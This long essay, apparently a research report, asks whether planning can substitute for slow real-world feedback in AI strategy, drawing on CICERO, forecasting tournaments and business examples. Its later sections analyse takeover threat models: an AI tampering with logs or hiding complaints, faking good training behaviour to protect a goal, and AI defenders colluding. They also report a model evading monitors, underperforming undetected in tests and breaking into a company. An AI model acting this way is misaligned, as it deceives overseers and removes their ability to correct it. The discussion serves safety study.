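The theorem rules out one way around the ground-truth bottleneck, because no method of training on short tasks can produce a general long-horizon agent that lacks an accurate model of its world. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. If nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, the agent has to learn during the task, and it can learn only as fast as its environment responds.

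But the theorem doesn't require the model to come from the results of long tasks. Richens and colleagues trained an agent on records of random actions in an artificial world with 20 situations and five possible actions. With longer records, the agent could achieve longer sequences of goals, and the model they extracted from its choices became more accurate. Extracting the model worked even though the agent failed completely on some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. In this tiny world, a record of what each action did was enough for the agent to become competent at long tasks.

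Several of the theorem's conditions fail in business. It assumes that the agent can see its whole situation, the probabilities never change, and every situation can be reached from every other. A firm can't see its rivals' plans, markets change, and a bankrupt company may never return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their situation. It also shows that the proof needs only long goals made up of two different subgoals, so the agent can be less general than the original theorem requires.

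Both papers show that an agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to simulate and compare plans. The theorem therefore supports the need for a world model but does not show that planning is the best way to use one.

### Moon landings and practice

People are the most familiar example of long-term skill without long-term training. Those who planned the first moon landing had no earlier landing to learn from. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the risks of brain-like AI, uses such projects to argue that people can plan and carry out ambitious work without help from a more intelligent being. He points out that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design, although none of these has an obvious connection to survival on the African savannah.

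If this is right, some learning method can work on tasks far beyond those that shaped it, so long-horizon skill does not always require thousands of completed long-horizon attempts. That would be a strong answer to Barak and Edelman's claim that slow feedback leaves AI with little advantage in strategy. But two replies suggest that people receive more relevant feedback than the moon landing example implies.

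People can prepare for long projects by practising on shorter ones, though students who have written only short essays often struggle with a long research paper, and good project leaders have usually worked on several projects of similar length. The American space programme built up to the moon landing in stages. The Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 practised meeting and docking in orbit, Apollo 8 flew around the moon in 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the landing two months before Apollo 11. Each flight produced results within days, and engineers could test rockets and spacecraft on the ground.

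If this reply is correct, people still need far fewer examples than current AI systems do. An executive who starts a first ten-year strategy at 30 can finish only three by 60. If those three cases and some shorter ones are enough to develop good judgement, the important human advantage may be learning from little data rather than planning without any.

The other reply is that people learn most long-term plans from other people. A school leaver may apply to university because others in that position do, without ever having used a mental model to compare the results of several careers. Company founders learn to raise money, hire staff and persist after setbacks by copying other founders. Over generations, people copied the habits of successful groups more often, so earlier successes and failures provided feedback that no individual had to collect.

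The account has trouble explaining plans with little precedent, and much of the support for it comes from people's impressions of their own thinking. Still, ordinary business strategy depends heavily on inherited practice. The pump-maker's executive learned from others that a firm needs enough cash to repay its loans. A language model can learn many of the same practices from text, so this reply is less discouraging for AI than it first appears. It implies that some of the ground truth is already in the historical record, where a model can learn it without waiting another ten years.

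Byrnes doubts that language models can use this inheritance as people do. He expects they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, however much developers improve their training and the software around them, though he thinks a different kind of AI eventually will. In his view, present methods add skills through huge amounts of computation and engineering, while people can work out how to do an unfamiliar job for themselves.

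Byrnes states this prediction about language models without arguing for it in the essay. The example of human planners shows that skill can extend to much longer tasks, but it doesn't show which learning methods can achieve this or how much practice they need, so it can't establish the prediction either.

### Why longer training has not slowed progress

Longer tasks also provide less feedback for the same amount of computation. If each attempt takes 100 times as much computation, the model receives one-hundredth as many final rewards. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel asked whether progress would slow once a model had to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. By 2026 progress had not obviously slowed, and in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* he offered $20,000 in prizes for essays on questions including what this argument had missed.

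In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that developers may have learned to use their computers much more efficiently. A single programming error can waste much of a training run, so fixing such errors could save more computing time than long tasks add. He also argues that people judge the pace of progress badly once models approach their own ability, which makes a slowdown hard to notice.

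Goedecke suggests that models needed persistence as well as intelligence. He discusses tests on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Ten disks require at least 1,023 moves. He says models could write a program to solve the larger puzzles but failed them because they saw how many steps were needed and refused to try. He guesses that training on longer tasks taught models to keep going.

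Persistence is a general habit, so a modest number of long examples might improve performance on many kinds of long task. This would fit Men and colleagues' finding that practice can strengthen a planning pattern across settings. Persistence would help the pump-maker's adviser finish a thorough analysis, but it wouldn't help the adviser judge whether the analysis was right. Goedecke presents the idea as a personal theory and doesn't test it.

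*Why is AI still scaling?* attributes most of AI's continued progress to better pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data. On this view, pre-training sets the limit on what a model can do, and reinforcement learning helps the model reach that limit. The essay points out that several large improvements came with newly pre-trained models. Better products may also have made existing abilities more useful, such as by letting a model read files and run programs. If this account is correct, the shortage of rewards on long tasks slowed progress less than expected because rewards were not the main source of new ability.

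The two explanations have different consequences for strategy. Better pre-training could improve a model's knowledge of how firms and markets develop without training on ten-year tasks, while persistence would mainly help it use the knowledge it already has. Patel's account of the market for training environments suggests a third explanation, that developers bought direct practice on many of the tasks where models improved. Such practice would be hard to provide for ten-year strategies.

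Researchers could help separate these explanations by capping the length of a large language model's practice tasks while improving its pre-training, then measuring its success on much longer tasks. If that success kept rising as pre-training improved, better knowledge could explain the gain without longer practice. None of the answers to Patel's question includes such a test.

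## Whether politics, markets and organisations can be predicted well enough to plan in

A system that had learned to plan over long periods could still plan only as far ahead as the world is predictable. The argument's fifth premise is that politics, markets and organisations are predictable enough to plan several years ahead. Barak and Edelman doubt this. They accept that AI systems will process information far better than people do, but expect this advantage to matter much less for ten-year strategies than for engineering or medicine.

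### Diminishing returns to foresight

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a detailed numerical model easily beats a simple rule of thumb. As the horizon grows, both get worse and the detailed model's advantage shrinks, until neither does better than the average for the time of year. If social events behave the same way, extra intelligence helps most at intermediate horizons.

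Better data might help so little because errors compound. Suppose any error in the pump-maker's picture of its market doubles every year, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. An initial error of 1% allows about 6.6 years of useful forecasts, because doubling 6.6 times multiplies an error by about 100. An initial error of 0.1% allows about ten years. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore adds only about 3.3 years.

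These returns are small but never reach zero, and nobody knows how fast errors grow in the pump market. Barak and Edelman call their graph of the effect a cartoon. Some quantities also stay predictable for much longer than others. We can predict that January in London will be colder than July, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next January. Similarly, the pump-maker may know that a city's old pumps will wear out in the 2030s without being able to predict orders in any one year.

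### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. The human executive's adviser can explain its recommendation in terms of a familiar measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive's strategy might have no such explanation. Like a queen sacrifice in chess, it could depend on a huge tree of moves and replies, and the board would have to trust the strategy for years.

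Barak and Edelman think real life is too unpredictable for such elaborate strategies to be worth much. They can't rule out that an AI executive would have superhuman intuition, but they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022.

Their evidence about people is Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. They argue that if skill at processing information were the key to running a large organisation, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

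| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

A commenter calls this the essay's weakest point, arguing that chief executives are still quite clever and that the test measures only some of the abilities that could help them. The commenter adds that experience also matters a great deal and that firms don't always choose the best candidate. If anything, in the commenter's view, executives' high pay and above-average scores suggest that their ability has a large effect on their firms.

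The objection is convincing. Suppose firms could pick the best manager out of every thousand men, and managerial skill had a correlation of only 0.25 with the test score. The chosen managers would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for large firms. The Swedish data are therefore consistent with intelligence helping executives but other qualities helping more. Scores also rise with firm size, which is hard to explain if intelligence doesn't help executives at all.

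### Why social events are harder than the weather

Weather is hard to forecast mainly because small differences grow into large ones. This happens in business too, when a chance meeting leads to a merger or one faulty pump ruins a reputation. But strategy has three difficulties that weather forecasting doesn't.

Unlike storms, people respond to the plans others make. If the pump-maker builds a large factory, a rival may cut its prices, look for another market or build its own factory. The rival's choice depends partly on what it expects the pump-maker to do next, so each firm is trying to predict the other.

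Past data also show which things happened together, not what an action would cause. Firms that bought their suppliers may have grown faster than firms that didn't, but perhaps only firms that were already doing well could afford to buy one. A model trained on these records could predict accurately which firms will grow and still be wrong about whether the pump-maker should make the purchase.

Finally, some situations have no precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post based partly on conversations with forecasting researchers, gives AI as an example. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. The post counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Good forecasters usually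 start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work badly when a field is changing quickly. Some experts think there is no special problem, because all these forecasts depend on the same underlying trend, so their errors amount to one large mistake.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how economists used statistical relationships from the past to advise governments on new policies. He pointed out that those relationships depended on what people expected under the old policies, so a new policy could change them.

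For example, suppose the pump-maker has held three surprise sales in ten years, and each raised that month's orders by 30%. A model trained on these records might recommend a sale every March. After a year or two, customers would notice the pattern and put off their January and February orders until the sale. Orders would still jump in March, but the firm would sell about as many pumps over the year as before, at lower prices.

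The model's mistake arises because its data show only how customers respond to sales they don't expect. More data of this kind would not correct it, and neither would choosing the sale dates at random to rule out a hidden cause. To predict the effect of a regular sale, the model has to represent what customers want and know, then derive what they would do under the new policy.

### How CICERO predicted other players

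CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is evidence that human behaviour can be predicted well enough to plan around. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private each turn, then all move at once, and they are free to break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how CICERO chose its moves in 2022.

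1. An imitation model, trained on games between people, predicted what each player would do from the board and that player's conversation with CICERO.
2. A planner adjusted these predictions to take account of what each player would gain from other moves.
3. The planner sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves. It gave more weight to moves that tend to occur together, because allies coordinate in messages that CICERO can't see.
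4. It chose the move with the highest expected value against these combinations, with a small penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make in its position.
5. A language model wrote messages that fitted the planned moves, and filters removed many that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

CICERO recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message. The most important step is the adjustment for players' interests, which uses a method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants to maximise

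expected value − λ · *D*

where *D* measures how far the player's choices depart from the imitation model's prediction (technically, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the imitation model gives a move the probability τ, and the move's expected value is *Q*, its new probability is proportional to

τ · e^(*Q*/λ)

Suppose the imitation model gives a 90% probability that an ally will keep a promise, but the ally would gain 0.1 by breaking it. With λ = 0.1, the predicted chance of betrayal rises from 10% to about 23%. With λ = 0.03, it rises to about 76%. A smaller λ therefore gives more weight to people's self-interest and less to their usual behaviour. CICERO had no separate test for lies and relied on this calculation to tell when keeping a promise would be against a player's interests.

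CICERO played 40 games in an online league without the other players knowing it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It won an eight-game tournament and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

This took a large amount of ground truth. The researchers had records of 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. The program learned its value function through self-play, finishing many games under the official rules, with a penalty that kept its moves close to those people make.

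A tournament of Diplomacy without conversation shows why the human records mattered. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the tournament, in which four programs and 62 people played 200 games. DORA, a program that had learned entirely from self-play, scored 13%, slightly below the one-seventh average, and ranked 32nd of 43, although the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy. A program that also used human games scored 27% and came first, but the margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

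DORA had the exact rules, unlimited practice and search, but it lacked an accurate model of how people play. A minimax program doesn't need such a model in chess, but in a game that rewards cooperation, a player needs to know which of many reasonable customs the others follow. The tournament therefore supports the rival thesis that planning only changes where ground truth is needed, because the ground truth DORA lacked was in records of human behaviour.

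Later tests suggest that CICERO's advantage came mostly from choosing good moves rather than from talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had CICERO play two dozen games of Diplomacy against people. It won nearly all of them, but the human players could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. In 180 games between copies of CICERO, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing as France instead of the median country added 2.8. The games between copies can't show how much talking helps against people.

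CICERO also avoided most of the problem of long-term prediction by predicting people's moves only for the current turn and relying on its value function for the rest of the game. It didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship ten turns later, which the researchers list as a limitation. For the pump-maker, CICERO is good evidence that a program can predict how rivals will respond to its next move, if the program has thousands of records of similar rivals in similar positions.

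### AI forecasts of real events

Unlike Diplomacy, real events have no fixed list of moves. The best evidence on how well AI predicts them comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people and programs give probabilities for questions such as whether a law will pass by a certain date. The strongest human forecasters in these tournaments are called superforecasters. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, uses questions whose outcomes are unknown when a system answers, so the answers can't be in its training data, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out.

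AI has improved quickly at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in four successive quarterly contests on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September. One person built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

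The claim of parity is open to dispute. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The people in the Metaculus Cup weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters either.

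Good Judgment's more serious objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. About half of ForecastBench's question types come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. When researchers showed the market prices to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of forecasters tested, none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. This matters for strategy because there is no market price to copy for the pump-maker's plans.

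Most of the evidence also covers short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known results are mainly those with the shortest horizons. The evidence for longer periods comes from forecasts made by people.

| How far ahead | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly short periods | AI systems on ForecastBench | Indistinguishable from the estimated level of superforecasters |
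| Up to four months | AI systems in the Metaculus Cup | First, second and fifth |
| 300 days | Superforecasters | As reliable as ordinary forecasters at 60 days |
| A few years | The best human forecasters | Falling towards chance |

The third row comes from the Hindustan Times's description of a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. It counts against a strong version of Barak and Edelman's claim, because greater skill allowed people to see five times as far ahead. The last row supports Barak and Edelman. It comes from the essay *Playing in the dark*, which summarises Philip Tetlock's decades of research on expert predictions. No one yet knows where AI systems will reach their limit. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, believes that people still predict better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

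### Simulated customers

The pump-maker might care more about what its customers will do than about world events. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict individual people's survey answers. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the model each transcript, and had it answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's real ones 85% as well as the person's own answers matched when they retook the survey two weeks later.

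A simulated panel like this could help the pump-maker test an advertisement or a new design. But the survey covered people's existing opinions and circumstances, so it didn't test whether the model could predict what they would do after a year of March sales, the kind of change the Lucas critique is about. What people say in a survey can also differ from what they buy.

### What a good forecast leaves out

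Most tournament questions ask about events that the forecaster can't affect. A planner needs to predict what would happen after each possible action, such as whether profits will rise if the firm buys its supplier. Astral Codex Ten calls these predictions conditional forecasts. It reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them, about a year before the post, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Newer systems may be better, and the institute is preparing another test.

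Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead a planner to choose the wrong action. In the post's example, a forecaster might correctly say that the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election, because an already bad economy would help them win. This wouldn't mean that a Democratic victory harms the economy. A system could try to separate causation from correlation by making a forecast for every combination of other relevant facts. Ten true-or-false facts would require 1,024 forecasts, which would be absurd to ask of a person but might take an AI system only a little more computing time. The method still fails if the system leaves out an important fact.

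Checking a causal forecast is harder because nobody can run the same year twice. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see directly what that decision causes. This can test whether an AI system distinguishes conditional from causal questions, though a system that predicts Freeciv well may still predict a real market badly.

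A single probability may be of little use to a decision-maker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a FutureSearch system about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. In five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. A donor also needs to know the chance without the project. If that is 6%, the project adds one percentage point, and if it is 1%, the project adds six. Nobody will be able to score even the original forecast for many years.

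Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. Searching over plans adds to the difficulty, because a planner that compares thousands of conditional forecasts tends to choose plans whose forecasts are too optimistic (the optimiser's curse).

### Doing better than rivals

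A strategist's forecasts may not need to be accurate as long as they are better than a competitor's. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, another AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. Both profited wherever their probabilities were better than the market's, even when they were uncertain of the outcome.

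The larger result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played some part. The return also depended on making many bets in quick succession and reinvesting the winnings. *Playing in the dark* compares strategy to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck matters more than skill until they have played roughly 100,000 hands. If an adviser picks the better of two strategies 55% of the time, it would take about 400 decisions to tell this reliably from guessing. The pump-maker makes one such decision a decade, so it couldn't confirm that the adviser had an edge, even though the edge would still be worth having.

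The pump-maker's rivals can buy the same advice. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An executive who buys these forecasts is close to Barak and Edelman's picture of a human executive with AI advisers. A firm run entirely by AI would have an advantage only if it used the forecasts much better than a person could.

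### Plans that need less foresight

The pump-maker could also choose a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures. Suppose it needs a secure supply of parts, and can either borrow to buy its supplier or sign a long contract with it. The table gives the profit, in millions, from each choice.

| Demand over ten years | Buy the supplier | Sign a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | 100 | 60 |
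| Stays level | 20 | 30 |
| Falls | −60 | 10 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, as the firm's forecast says, buying the supplier has an expected profit of 68 million, against 49 million for the contract. If the true probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, the contract is better, with an expected profit of 36 million against 28 million. The contract also makes a profit in all three futures, so a firm that doubts its forecast has good reason to choose it.

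A robust plan, one that works almost regardless of what happens, reduces the need for accurate probabilities. But the firm still has to predict how each plan would turn out in each future, and it can't prepare for a future that nobody has thought of. *Playing in the dark* recommends holding many varied bets, as a venture fund does, so that a few great successes pay for the failures. An investor with shares in fifty firms can do this more easily than a single pump-maker. If the best plan is a robust one, the case for an AI chief executive is also weaker, because extra foresight adds less to the plan and a human executive may well find the same one.

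Replanning also shortens the forecasts a firm needs. CICERO replanned every turn, and predicting one turn ahead was enough to beat most people, but only because its value function had been trained on many finished games. The pump-maker has few finished strategies from which to learn how good its position is at the end of a year.

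## What the answer implies for AI risk and for oversight

Barak and Edelman's essay is about the danger that AI systems with goals of their own could take control away from people. A system that did this would probably have to carry out long plans against opposition, so whether planning can replace feedback affects how soon AI could become dangerous in this way.

### How much time there is for safety work

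If strategic skill can be learned only from the results of long strategies, AI should remain weak at strategy for years after it becomes excellent at programming and mathematics. Researchers could then use AI for programming and mathematics to make later systems safer before a dangerous AI strategist exists.

If planning can replace those results, there may be little or no lag. Strategic ability would rise whenever models predicted better or someone paid for more inference-time compute. It could rise without new training, so tests at a model's release might underestimate it.

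The rival thesis implies something in between. If ground truth is needed to make the world model accurate, rather than to train strategic skill directly, progress depends on how quickly developers can collect data on how people and institutions respond to one another. CICERO's designers had records of more than 125,000 games. A company whose AI advises thousands of firms, and that sees the results, could collect comparable data on business far faster than the pump-maker could alone.

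A lag in strategic skill would not make AI safe in the meantime, because AI can learn some dangerous skills from quick feedback. An attempt to break into a computer system often succeeds or fails within hours. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

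### Long-term AI against people with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. They say an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was pursuing that goal. The second, stronger hypothesis is that in several key fields, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

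They think the second is necessary because an AI with long-term goals that tried to take over would have to beat people who had powerful AI tools of their own. These could include systems that write software, detect misinformation or monitor other AIs, none of which needs a goal beyond its present task.

Barak and Edelman doubt that it could, mainly because they expect diminishing returns from extra foresight. They also suggest that developers could extract the useful short-term parts of a long-term system and use those instead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who criticised their use of the Swedish test scores, replied that he knew of no compelling example of this and that it wasn't clear how to do it even in principle.

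He also thinks they underestimate how hard it would be to use AI to contain AI. If AI systems become better than people at most short tasks, people will depend on some of them to restrain the others. Defenders built with the same methods might share the same faults and join the systems they were supposed to stop. Barak and Edelman's comparison therefore depends on whether people can trust their short-term AIs, as well as on how capable those AIs are.

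### Two routes from short tasks to long-term goals

Barak and Edelman expect most powerful AI to learn from short-term objectives, and they doubt that such training would reliably produce long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now in order to collect easy rewards later. They expect that it wouldn't, because training rewards each task separately. Similarly, GPT-3 doesn't start repeating one word to make the rest of its text easier to predict.

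Christiano describes two ways long-term goals could arise anyway. The first begins with an attempt to correct bad behaviour. Suppose the pump-maker trains an AI programmer on what customers report in the first hour after each update to its ordering software.

1. The AI learns to produce good reports, and one way to do this is to hide complaints or alter the logs.
2. A month later, the firm discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI against it.
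3. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in ways that the firm would discover within a month.

In the second case, the AI now takes account of events a month away, although the firm only wanted good software. If the firm later punishes tampering that it discovers after a year, the AI can come to take account of events a year away. Selection could have a similar effect. If 95% of AI systems tampered at every opportunity and 5% behaved well for the sake of some long-term goal, removing the tamperers would leave only the systems with long-term goals.

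The firm could avoid this by judging the code without running it, much as MONA relies on an overseer's approval, but running a program is a very useful way to find out whether it works. Christiano guessed in 2022 that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem under existing methods. Another participant objected that a dishonest AI harms the company using it, much as a dishonest employee does, so companies would have good reason to find the cause. One reply was that companies might find it cheaper to train away the visible symptoms.

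In the second route, which requires no tampering, an AI happens to acquire some long-term goal during training. If it understands that training could change the goal, it has a reason to perform well so that the goal stays unchanged. Many long-term goals would lead to the same good performance, and trainers who look only at behaviour couldn't distinguish them from a simple wish to do the task. Christiano called this speculative and gave it about a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes. One objection is that such an AI has to work out, in each task, that performing well serves its goal, and training might favour a system that does the task without this extra reasoning.

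Both routes could give an AI long-term goals without making it good at ten-year plans. Slow feedback on strategy might therefore limit what the AI could achieve without preventing it from having such goals. It could still use short-term skills to pursue them, for example by hiding evidence from the people who check its work.

### Failures that people can and cannot correct

Steven Byrnes, who used the moon landing to argue that long-term skill doesn't need long-term training, also argues that slow feedback is a much smaller obstacle to making money with AI than to making AI safe. Most business failures eventually become obvious. A firm that hires a bad head of marketing will notice that it has few new customers.

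Byrnes imagines an owner who gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if the AI turns it into $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or other tricks. The owner doesn't need to understand any of the AI's decisions, because the result and the checks are enough. Judging the AI after the fact can't work for an AI takeover, since people who had lost control could no longer withhold the reward or retrain the system. Byrnes therefore expects this method to bring large profits until the takeover happens.

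He was responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) takes some comfort from the fact that the difficulty of evaluation also slows the research that makes AI more capable. For example, an AI might flatter a developer's mistaken ideas about how to build a stronger model, and the resulting plan would fail. Carlsmith counts the shortage of feedback on long tasks among these problems. Companies have strong financial reasons to solve them, and their solutions could also help safety researchers.

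Byrnes answers that the same argument would prove that no person could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed. But his example assumes an AI that can already make and carry out long plans. The promised reward gives that AI a goal, whereas teaching an AI to plan would take many attempts, and each attempt at a billion-dollar business produces one result after several years. Carlsmith's point about training therefore still holds. The asymmetry also holds, because people could learn more from a failed business, even if very slowly, than from a takeover.

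Carlsmith accepts much of this. A failed training run costs money and the developer tries again, but a developer who makes a mistake in arguing that a dangerous system is safe may not get a second attempt. He also thinks some safety research is unusually hard to judge. Capabilities researchers often have a score to improve, and experiments can settle many safety questions, but researchers can only think and argue about others, such as whether an untested overall strategy is sound. In the discussion of his essay, he agreed that capabilities research may be easier to automate.

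*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers could make systematic, undetected errors on such questions even without intending to deceive. Even correct findings could add up to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. The problem is smaller where safety work has a measurable target. Anthropic gives deception and resistance to misuse as examples, because public benchmarks already exist for both. A lag in AI's strategic ability would therefore help most with safety problems that researchers can test quickly, and much less with those that, like strategy, provide little feedback.

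### What a planner's records can show

If an AI makes a decision by searching over plans, people can keep a record of the goal, the alternatives and the predicted results. In the pump-maker's choice between buying its supplier and signing a contract, a trained policy might only output "buy". A planner's record would also show the expected profit from each option and the 70% chance of growing demand used to calculate it. A director who thought growth less likely could lower that figure, run the search again and see whether the contract now had the higher expected profit.

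The board could also change the goal without retraining the system, for instance by adding a penalty for redundancies. If the system were a policy instead, the board would usually have to infer its goal from many decisions, and good behaviour can be misleading, as the second of Christiano's routes shows.

But a complete record can be too large to read. If a rival has ten possible responses each year, a five-year plan that covers every sequence of responses has 100,000 branches. The AI chief executive in Barak and Edelman's essay might have no shorter explanation. However, they note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a complex system might be able to explain itself to a simple checker. That works well for a mathematical proof. In business, a checker can confirm that the plan follows from the predictions, but not that a rival will behave as predicted.

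Many planners, including MuZero and those that use JEPA models, also work with codes that people can't read. A record of their rejected plans would show which actions they considered but not the outcomes they predicted. A decoder could turn the codes into pictures, though it might add details that the planner never used or leave out some that it did. The evaluator can be just as opaque, since a value function scores a plan without giving a reason.

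Reasoning models seem easier to oversee because they write their plans in ordinary language, and these records have already helped investigators. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports on an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the investigation, said it would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts.

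However, the written reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

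These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in the text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

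Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long written chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Companies also have an incentive to move reasoning out of the text altogether. Looped transformers run the same layers of a network repeatedly before producing each piece of text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts fear that other companies will extend this technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

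### Governing inference-time compute

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Parts of the European Union's AI Act use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a California law uses 10²⁶. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model below the threshold could match one above it by using more computation when it answers. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much computation to answer and performs like one trained with 10²⁷.

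That example is consistent with the ratio Ord cites, in which ten times as much inference-time compute improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. Four such increases would match between 81 and 10,000 times as much training. But Ord notes that performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases in inference-time compute, and that the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. He therefore sees a reason to adjust the thresholds, but not necessarily to abandon them.

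Expensive inference would also slow the spread of a new ability. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study the systems. A stolen model would be less valuable to a thief who wanted to use it widely, because the thief would still have to pay for the computation.

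Strategy may be an exception, because a few good decisions can matter a great deal. A firm or government that makes one major choice a year, or someone with a stolen model and a single harmful project, could afford to spend 100,000 times the usual amount on it. But Ord expects extra inference to help most where people can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming. For a ten-year plan, a search with more computation could just find more ways to exploit errors in the model and the evaluator.

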